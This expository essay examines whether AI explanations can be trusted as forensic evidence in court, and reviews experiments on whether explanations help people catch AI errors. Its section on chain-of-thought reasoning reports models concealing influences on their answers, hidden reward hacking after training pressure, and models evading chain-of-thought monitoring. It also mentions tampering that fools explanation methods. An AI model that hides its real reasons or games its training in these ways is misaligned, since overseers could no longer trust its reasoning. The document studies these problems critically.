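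In an invented example, software gives a pair of bullets a score of 0.90. An expert might testify that if the correlation had been 0.6 instead of 0.8 and nothing else had changed, the score would have been below 0.5. That testimony would describe only how the software behaves. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's output to a woman's trust in a man because he is a Capricorn. His star sign explains why she trusts him but gives nobody else a reason to trust him.

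### Saliency maps

Saliency maps for neural networks go back to at least 2013, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published a method for image classifiers. The two main ways to make a saliency map require different access to the model.

Perturbation methods cover up parts of a picture and measure how the output changes. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) describe CorrRISE, a perturbation method for face recognition. In their tests, it made 500 random masks for each pair of photographs, and each mask had ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels. It ran the face matcher on the masked pictures and calculated how strongly the visibility of each area correlated with the similarity score. CorrRISE puts the areas that raised the score on one map and the areas that lowered it on another.

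Some explanation methods require only that the user can run the software on edited photographs, though they may take many runs. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* reports that one of these, xFace, needs 2,260 runs to produce one explanation map.

The expert has to choose what to put over the covered areas, and no option is ideal. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares add sharp edges, which the network may treat as features. Blurring avoids the edges but may not remove the information, because modern networks perform well on blurred images.

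Gradient methods are quicker but need access to the model's internals. The best known is Grad-CAM, which dates from 2016. It takes one of the network's last layers, a grid of 7 by 7 cells in Zhang and Günther's examples, and calculates how much each cell mattered to the output. It then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours the picture to show how much each area mattered.

Stretching the grid over the photograph assumes that each cell depends only on the part of the photograph beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this by calculating which pixels affected each cell. The assumption held fairly well in a shallower face-recognition network. In deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid depended on pixels in the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map from such a network could colour the forehead when the network had relied on the eyes or nose. That would be a serious mistake in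 front of a jury, and nobody could detect it from the map alone.

Zhang and Günther's own method, FAME, gradually changes the photograph to reduce the similarity score, then maps the pixels that changed most. This avoids stretching a coarse grid, but the raw map is so fine-grained that they blur it to show broader regions. Somebody has to choose how much to blur it. They also doubt whether a map of dissimilar areas always makes sense, because if two photographs show different people, it is hard to say which parts of the faces should differ most.

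Some researchers add labels to the maps. In an example from *Found in Translation* (2025), a face matcher gave two photographs a similarity score of 0.94. The map marked the eyes as dissimilar and the rest of the face as similar, and a table listed each named part's contribution. Named parts are easier to discuss in court than an unlabelled map. The labels show that the eyes lowered the score, but not whether the reason was their shape, their spacing or a reflection in a pair of glasses.

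The claims the expert can make depend on how she made the map. With a perturbation method, she could testify that covering one part of the photograph lowered the score more than covering any other part, but not that the software recognised the defendant's eyes. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that such maps often highlight important regions but don't give a full explanation that users or forensic analysts can understand.

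### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can supply that kind of account in fluent English. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Each model was given 200,000 pairs of faces and asked to score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 and justify the score. One model, Gemma, gave a pair 0.55 and wrote that both people had an oval face and high cheekbones, then described the differences.

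This method needs the least access of the five, since anyone who can send pictures to the model can ask it for reasons. The expert chooses the model, the wording of the request and the length of the answer, and these choices can affect the justification. Estrada-Real and colleagues prompted the models to consider features such as the eyes, nose and jawline and to ignore clothing and background. A justification may therefore discuss the jawline because the request mentioned it, even if the jawline did not affect the score.

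In the example, the model also gives the score before the justification. Because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, the written justification could not have led to the score.

Some of the justifications accompanied confident mistakes. Gemma falsely matched photographs of two different people with a score of 0.92, writing that their eyes, noses and mouths were "nearly identical". The two people did look alike, and Estrada-Real and colleagues judged the explanation specific, consistent with the score and grounded in the pictures.

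Written reasons can sometimes help expose an error. Another model, InternVL, labelled two photographs of the same person as a man and a woman. One photograph contained a second face, and the person being compared had turned their head sharply. Anyone who read the explanation and looked at the photographs would have had good reason to doubt the result.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also tested whether a third model made better decisions when it received the first two models' justifications as well as their scores. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The best combination had a rate of 1.17% with the scores alone and 1.22% with the justifications added. When the third model could also see the photographs, the best rates were 1.08% without the justifications and 1.06% with them. The justifications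 therefore barely changed accuracy overall, although they may have influenced the third model when the first two disagreed. Estrada-Real and colleagues argue that the justifications are mainly valuable because they make the result easier to interpret. This may be true, but it is worrying for a court, because the text could make a result more persuasive without making it more likely to be right.

A model trained specifically to explain face comparisons can still give explanations that do not reflect how it reached its decision. *VerLM* (2026) presents a model that decides whether two faces match and explains the decision briefly or in detail. According to Estrada-Real and colleagues, Llama 2, another language model, wrote the example explanations used to train it, and VerLM's developers did not analyse how often Llama 2 invented details. VerLM could have learned to write convincing explanations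 without learning to describe its own calculation.

Language models are known to invent details when they explain their verdicts on images. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting fake facial images, reviews research in which models justified their verdicts with false descriptions, such as a distortion that was not in the picture. Estrada-Real and colleagues report a similar problem in face matching. Language models became more accurate when given a specialist face-matching system's score and decision, but their explanations still referred to facial features that nobody could verify or that did not exist.

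An expert could safely testify only that the model, when prompted to justify its score, wrote that the noses were similar. Jurors can compare the noses in the photographs themselves, but they cannot tell from the text whether the noses affected the score.

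## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

To find out whether the noses affected the score, somebody has to compare the explanation with what the model does. Many explanations turn out not to match the model's behaviour.

Some statements about a model are easy to test. If an expert testifies that covering the eyes lowered a face-match score from 0.94 to 0.60, anyone with the same software and photographs can cover the eyes and read the new score. One of Goode's LIME explanations of the bullet algorithm failed a similarly simple test, because its imitation of the forest gave the wrong score. A statement that the eyes contributed most, or that they contributed 40% of the score, is much harder to test.

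### Why there is usually no single correct explanation

In the SHAP example, the correlation contributed 0.30 in one of the two possible orders and 0.60 in the other, and its credit of 0.45 was the average. All three figures are accurate, and no experiment on the program could show that one of them is the correlation's real contribution. Similarly, if a bank vault opens only when two people turn their keys, both keys are necessary, and there is no fact about what share of the opening belongs to each.

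Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated black-box model there is no mathematically unique way to measure how much each feature contributed. LIME and SHAP measure different things, and a researcher could also retrain the model without a feature, or measure how far the feature's value would have to change to alter the result. All of these measures are sensible, but they can rank the features differently. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, in which a computer sorts data into groups and nobody can say which of two sensible groupings is more correct.

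Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote *The Right to a Glass Box*, argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original (quoted in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). This is a good argument against expecting a complete account of the calculation, but a narrow statement, such as what happened when someone covered the eyes, can be entirely accurate and still leave out nearly everything else.

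### Why opposed interests matter

If several explanations are equally defensible, it matters who picks one. Bordt and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. The person who provides the explanation and the person who receives it have opposed interests.
2. The provider has many choices to make, and they change the explanation.
3. The recipient cannot show that a reasonable-looking choice was wrong.
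4. So the provider can pick an explanation that suits her, and the recipient has no good way to contest it.

The paper's main example of opposed interests is a bank that has refused someone a loan. The customer wants a reason she can dispute, and the bank would rather give her one she can't. A criminal trial is at least as good an example. The argument holds even if the prosecution's expert is honest. If one explanation method highlights a man's jaw and another his shirt collar, she may sincerely decide that the second method has malfunctioned and show the jury the first method's result.

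Bordt and colleagues accept that a provider in a long-running relationship has a reason to be truthful, since it would lose the other side's trust by giving false explanations. A forensic laboratory that testifies in hundreds of cases could argue that it too has a reputation to protect, but that reputation is at risk only if somebody finds the false explanations.

Experiments on small public datasets show how much the choice of explanation method matters. In one, a model used 12 facts about a person from the 1994 US census to predict whether he or she earned more than $50,000, and it was right 87% of the time. Four attribution methods explained the same prediction for one person: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, which uses counterfactuals. Their answers were markedly different. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE attributed the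 most to capital gains.

Using only one method still leaves a choice of explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, a single counterfactual method produced more than 100 different explanations for each person. All of them described changes that would have altered the prediction, and the bank could show the applicant whichever it liked.

The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on records of diabetes patients. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions and were about equally accurate, but SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for the same patient. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that made the same decision. On the breast tumour data, many counterfactuals for a linear regression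 changed only one measurement, but no such counterfactual existed for a random forest.

These comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they seem, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The experiments do show that a developer who chooses between two equally good models also chooses the reasons people will hear. This is less of a concern in court, since a laboratory that bought its DNA software years ago did not choose it to improve the explanation in one case. The choice of explanation method and settings is more worrying, because an expert can make it after seeing the result.

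The recipient has no correct explanation to compare with the one she received. She can rule out an absurd method, such as one that gives the same explanation whatever the model does. She can also read the code to look for tampering. Tampering is possible because LIME and SHAP run the model on invented inputs, many of them unlike any real case. A developer could make the model behave one way on real cases and another way on strange ones, so that the explanation describes behaviour that never affects anybody. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier research that carried out such attacks. But she cannot learn from the code that the expert should have used a different sensible setting.

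They add that a defence expert can check whether the explanation matches the model only if she can run the model, and they advise her in that case to ignore the explanation and test the model directly. This goes slightly too far, because an expert paid for only ten hours may find the explanation useful for deciding which tests to run first. She could also produce a rival explanation using equally sensible settings. This would not prove the prosecution's explanation wrong, but it would show the jury that the explanation depended on someone's choice of settings.

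### The bullet example with harder reference data

Changing only the reference data can reverse a SHAP explanation. In the earlier calculation, SHAP gave 0.45 to feature A (the correlation) and 0.35 to feature B (the number of matching peaks). Most of the reference pairs in that calculation could have been obvious non-matches.

Now suppose that the expert uses a harder set, made up of true matches and of non-matches that look deceptively similar. Most of these pairs have a high correlation. She runs the same program on the same two lands and fills in the missing values from the new set:

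| Features known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The rest of the calculation is the same as before:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.325 |

The credits correctly sum to 0.40, the rise from 0.50 to 0.90. The match score is still 0.90, but the matching peaks now get more than four times as much credit as the correlation.

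Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this pair scored higher than ordinary pairs, and the second why it scored higher than pairs that are hard to tell apart. Correlation explains little of the second difference because most pairs that are hard to tell apart also have a high correlation. If the defence is that another gun of the same model fired the bullet, the second calculation is closer to what the jury has to decide. An expert who testifies that the correlation mattered most should at least add "compared with ordinary pairs".

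Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect with an artificial dataset containing two groups of people. When SHAP compared one person with everybody instead of with her own group, almost all the credit moved from one feature to the other. Defence counsel should ask for the reference data, and ask whether the expert chose it before or after seeing the credit each feature received.

### Checks an expert can run

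An expert with access to the model can still catch many bad explanations. One way is to replace what a copy of the model has learned with random numbers, or train the copy on random answers, and then generate the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it probably had little to do with what the original model learned. According to Hatherley and colleagues, a 2018 study by Adebayo and other researchers found that explanation methods gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

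Bordt and colleagues ran a similar test on the breast tumour data. They compared a model that was right 96% of the time with one trained on random labels, which was right 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both models correctly, since a useless model also gives some features more weight than others. But a juror who found the first model's chart convincing would probably have found the second's just as convincing.

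LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so running them repeatedly shows how much an explanation depends on chance. If the top feature changes from one run to the next, the expert should not tell the jury that there is a top feature. Stable results, however, do not prove that an explanation is true to the model. The two bullet calculations involve only two features and need no sampling, so each would give the same credits every time, but they would still differ on which feature mattered more.

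The expert can also try a second explanation method. Agreement is reassuring if the methods work differently, but less so if both feed the model the same kind of unrealistic input. Disagreement is a warning, but it does not show which explanation is wrong, or whether either is. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to limit the effect of misleading ones. That could reduce random errors, but it would not help with the two bullet calculations. They address different questions, so averaging them, which gives the correlation about 0.26 and the matching peaks about 0.34, does not answer either.

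The most informative check is to change whatever the explanation picked out and run the real model again. If an explanation attributes the score to the correlation, but lowering the correlation doesn't change the score, that is evidence against the explanation. The expert has to decide what to replace the correlation with, and her choice affects the result. Replacing the real correlation with values from the ordinary pairs lowers the average score from 0.90 to 0.30, but values from the harder pairs lower it only to 0.80. She should report the replacement along with the result. She should also keep the altered case realistic, because the court can learn little about real bullets from one with a near-perfect correlation and no matching peaks.

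### Cues that nobody thought to look for

The model that detected snow instead of wolves is an easy case because anyone can see that snow is irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal a misleading cue when nobody knows in advance what it is. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend explanations, discuss this finding and do not claim that explanations can reliably detect such cues.

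One reason is that an explanation can only use the features that the model receives. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and blood pressure. If smoking causes the disease but nobody recorded who smoked, the explanation may point to age. The bullet algorithm could mislead an expert in the same way. If dirt on the microscope left the same false ridge in both scans, the correlation would rise, and SHAP would credit the correlation because the program has no feature for dirt.

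In photographs, a cue can be spread across the whole picture. Suppose a face matcher gives higher scores to pairs of photographs taken with the same camera. The camera would affect colour and sharpness everywhere, including on the eyes and nose, so a map that highlighted the face would look sensible. To find the problem, somebody would have to suspect the camera and compare scores for same-camera and different-camera pairs. A busy lawyer who saw a sensible-looking map could easily decide that this check was unnecessary.

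### Reasoning that a language model writes before it answers

Many newer language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, unlike the reasons Gemma wrote after its scores, so it is a more promising kind of explanation. But it may still leave out something that influenced the answer more.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 models with downloadable weights explained their answers faithfully. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned the hint. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases and the best in 89.9%. When the hint was an opinion from somebody such as a professor, the overall figure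 was 53.9%.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Keyword counts cannot establish this, and a final answer may omit the hint simply because it is shorter. Still, a lawyer who receives only the final answer should ask for the full reasoning.

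The questions were academic, so these percentages do not apply directly to forensic work, but a similar problem could arise there. An officer might ask a model to compare two faces and mention that the man is already under arrest. The model could give a higher score because of the arrest but cite the jawline in its explanation.

Measuring the faithfulness of written reasoning involves as many choices as making a feature attribution. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three automated classifiers to check whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed its answer. The classifiers labelled 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the same cases faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one classifier, at 98.9%, and seventh under another, at 68.3%.

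The classifiers disagreed because some accepted any mention of the hint, while the strictest looked for signs that the model had relied on it. A model might write that the professor favours B, discuss the chemistry at length, and choose B. Whether that counts as acknowledging the hint depends on the classifier's definition. If a vendor tells a court that its model's reasoning is 95% faithful, counsel should ask what the vendor counted as faithful and why.

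Other checks change the reasoning or the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors in the question that the reasoning treated as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model comparing faces wrote that it relied on the nose, for example, an expert could swap in a different nose and ask again.

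*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. Written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to a long calculation, which a model has to work through in steps, than to a judgement that two faces look alike, which it may be able to make at once.

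Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model that Google released, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. Google was looking at reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without properly doing the task. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about constant.

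This was one small run, and it did not involve forensic evidence. Still, a company that sells face-matching software to the police has an obvious reason to train its model to write explanations that sound respectable in court. If the training penalised mentions of clothing or skin colour, the model might keep using them without mentioning them, so its explanations would sound better while revealing less about how it matched the faces.

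The problem may be growing. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's Astra model, reports that Astra has become much better at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what its reasoning shows. It quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". A court should not assume that a newer model's reasoning is a better record of how it reached its answer.

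### Approximate explanations in medicine and at trial

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them, just as scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. In their view, a doctor who can predict how an output would change if the patient's data changed has some understanding of the system, even if she cannot describe its calculation. They cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at such predictions, and evidence that explanations can help radiologists make more accurate decisions.

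An approximation is useful to someone who knows roughly how far off it is. An engineer can ignore air resistance when calculating how a brick falls, but knows not to for a feather. Goode's default LIME explanation would have misled anyone who did not also see how badly it fitted the model.

Medicine also has advantages that a trial lacks. A hospital, a doctor and the maker of a diagnostic tool all want the right diagnosis, although Bordt and colleagues call medical diagnosis cooperative only "to a degree". The doctor may use the tool every day and see many of her patients again, so she may learn when its explanations mislead her. A juror sees one explanation, from one side's witness, and may never find out whether it was misleading.

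Hatherley and colleagues also point out that people's explanations often do not match how they reached a judgement, and that doctors rely on expert colleagues anyway. They ask why software should have to meet a higher standard. The question is fair, but counsel can at least cross-examine a human witness about her reasons.

They suggest that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager says he is rejecting a proposal because there is no money for it, but his real concern is how it would affect his own job. If there really is no money, that is still a good reason to reject it. Similarly, an expert whose software has matched two faces might show the jury that the noses are alike. The jurors can look at the noses, and the likeness is some evidence whether or not the software used it. But the expert is then offering her own comparison of the faces,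 so the court should ask how often she gets such comparisons wrong, and whether she would have noticed the likeness if the software had not told her that the faces matched.

The argument from medicine works much better for the defence team's own preparation. An expert working for the defence lawyer has every reason to choose the most revealing method and to admit how rough the answer is. If her map suggests that a face match depended on a shadow across the forehead, she can run the software again on a frame of the video without the shadow and see whether it still reports a match.

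## Whether explanations help people catch wrong AI results

An expert who can rerun the software can test an explanation, but most lawyers, judges and jurors can only read it. Researchers have run dozens of experiments, mostly outside legal settings, on whether reading an explanation helps people notice that an AI result is wrong. They call accepting a wrong result "overreliance". An explanation could reduce overreliance by exposing a bad reason, or increase it by making a wrong result sound sensible.

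To find out which happens, an experiment has to compare people who see the result and an explanation with people who see only the result. It should also count the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong, but many studies take neither step.

### Averages across many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The studies measured how often people made the right decision. Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

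effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person given an AI's answer and an explanation does better than about 70% of people with no AI. An effect of 0.09 means that the same person does better than about 54% of people who saw only the AI's answer, where 50% would mean no difference. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the answer, so a vendor who quoted the 0.52 to a court as evidence that explanations work would be overstating what they add.

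Even the 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly and reported all their results. In the comparison with AI alone, studies at low risk of bias had an average effect of 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average was 0.11 for studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 for those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

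The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, explanations that showed similar cases 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02.

These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. A small overall effect could occur if explanations helped people catch many more mistakes but also led them to reject many correct answers. It could also occur if explanations led people to accept more correct answers but miss more mistakes.

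### Learning from feedback

One possible reason for the small effects is that people in most experiments never find out whether the AI was right. People who get this feedback over many cases can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies included groups that were told the right answer after each case (outcome feedback).

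When people had explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.48 to −0.11. When they had both, the effect was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Studies without explanations provided no evidence that feedback mattered.

Berger and colleagues calculated the effect of −0.31 by comparing the person and the AI working together with whichever of them did better alone. Suppose a person alone gets 60% of cases right, the AI alone 80%, and the person with explained AI 75%. The effect would be negative, even though the person improved by 15 percentage points. A negative effect also does not show that the explanations did harm, because people might have done just as badly with the AI's answer and no explanation.

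The reanalysis also does not show that feedback caused the difference. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between studies, and those with feedback may also have had easier tasks or clearer explanations. The result is a good reason to run a randomised experiment, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

A more recent experiment suggests that feedback is not enough. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and learned the right answer after each of 20 cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive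 or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. The neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in reliance on the AI. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

Twenty cases may be too few to learn from, and because everybody got feedback, the experiment cannot show what effect feedback had. Still, neutral explanations increased reliance the most in this experiment, so judges may not be able to make an explanation safe by removing its persuasive language.

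### Counting right and wrong results separately

When an AI program is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. For a choice between two answers, the arithmetic is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* is how often people accept its right answers, and *r* is how often they reject its wrong ones. If a program has falsely matched a defendant, a rise in *r* can help him but a rise in *a* cannot.

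Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured a and r separately. They showed 240 people advertisements for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. A language model gave advice on every car, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right for about 75% of them. Half of the participants also saw written explanations of the advice.

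Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4%

with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 = 65.4%

The explanations improved accuracy by three percentage points, which counted as a success under the planned statistical test, but there was no sign that they helped anyone catch a mistake. Someone who read only the headline result could easily think they did.

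The same experiment also tested the effect of showing some participants the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the written specifications, as well as its overall advice. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes would have slightly reduced participants' accuracy.

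People placed extra trust in the advice when the two verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. A face-matching report that listed separate scores for the eyes, nose and jaw could mislead a jury in the same way. Jurors might treat three high scores as three independent pieces of evidence, although one program produced them all from the same two photographs.

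Explanations can also affect how sure people feel. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing picture in grids of shapes. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their answer each time and earned more for getting it right.

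| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, and adding the explanation raised only their confidence. Both the increase and the group were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern is still worrying, because a juror who is more confident in a wrong match will be harder to convince that it is wrong.

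In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues split 100 people into five groups, and the AI was wrong in four puzzles out of ten. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers. People who instead saw how probable the AI considered each possible answer corrected 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. If a larger experiment confirmed them, courts would have reason to prefer the AI's probabilities to a language model's explanation.

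### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can help people catch AI mistakes when they make the AI's answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Their participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A line drawn through a maze makes checking easy because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. Raising the reward for a right answer also reduced overreliance.

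This could explain the best result for written explanations among the recent experiments. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
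| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They also did better than the AI's own 60%, which people working with AI often fail to do. This is a success, although each group had only 20 people and those given the explanations still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

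A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find an invalid step in the explanation without outside knowledge. The shape puzzles also contained everything needed, but readers had to translate a description in words back into shapes, which may be why the explanations helped less. Comparing faces is probably more like the shape puzzles, because a claim such as "the noses are similar" is much harder to check than a step in an argument.

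Another favourable result comes from Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*. In 2019 they recruited 4,302 people online to read sentences from radiology reports and decide whether each described something normal or abnormal. One group had no help, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and the words the AI had relied on. At least three people judged each sentence, and the majority view counted as the answer.

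The explanations helped most with sentences that the unaided group got wrong. When the AI was right about such a sentence, accuracy was 76.4% with the prediction alone and 88.9% with the explanation. When the AI was wrong too, accuracy rose from 25% to 50%. Explanations made no significant difference for sentences that the unaided group got right.

The rise from 25% to 50% matters most for catching errors. Some of the explanations presented words such as "left" or "cochlear nerve" as signs of an abnormality, and even a reader without medical training could doubt that "left" is one. These explanations worked because the reasons they showed were obviously bad, as with the snow behind the wolves.

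The result has limits. Participants chose between two answers, so guessing would also get 50% right. The unaided answers came from different people, so the experiment does not show that anyone changed their mind. The AI was a simple text classifier, and its explanation was a list of words from the sentence the participant was reading, which is easier to judge than anything most forensic tools offer.

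An explanation can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI program's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had got wrong. For each claim, participants could accept the verdict or ask for more research. They could also click on the same screen to open the two documents the AI had relied on. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI's certainty was high or low, and some saw only the verdict and the certainty as a percentage.

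| What people saw | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, but they made people less likely to open all the documents. This may have been efficient, since people did about as well while reading less. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But if an explanation leaves out the one document that contradicts the verdict, only someone who opens that document will see the contradiction.

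Having the documents one click away also mattered. Nearly everybody opened some of them, whereas in earlier research only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. A defence lawyer who receives a saliency map but has to file a motion to get the original photographs is in a much worse position than these participants.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Expertise should help, since experts can check a result against what they already know. Doctors, the experts researchers have tested most, catch many of the AI's errors, but it is less clear that explanations help them do so.

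In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two treatments for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI suggestion moved the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. A suggestion that also listed the most important features moved them by 85, so the explanation did not increase the advice's influence. The experiment didn't test whether the doctors caught errors, because there is no agreed correct dose.

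The paper also reviews earlier studies of bad advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI program that was wrong about a skin problem. In another, which tested a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor.

Saliency maps have done little better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, out of about 50, that the review rated at low risk of bias.

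The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description of the patient. Some worked alone, and others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw little more than a diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

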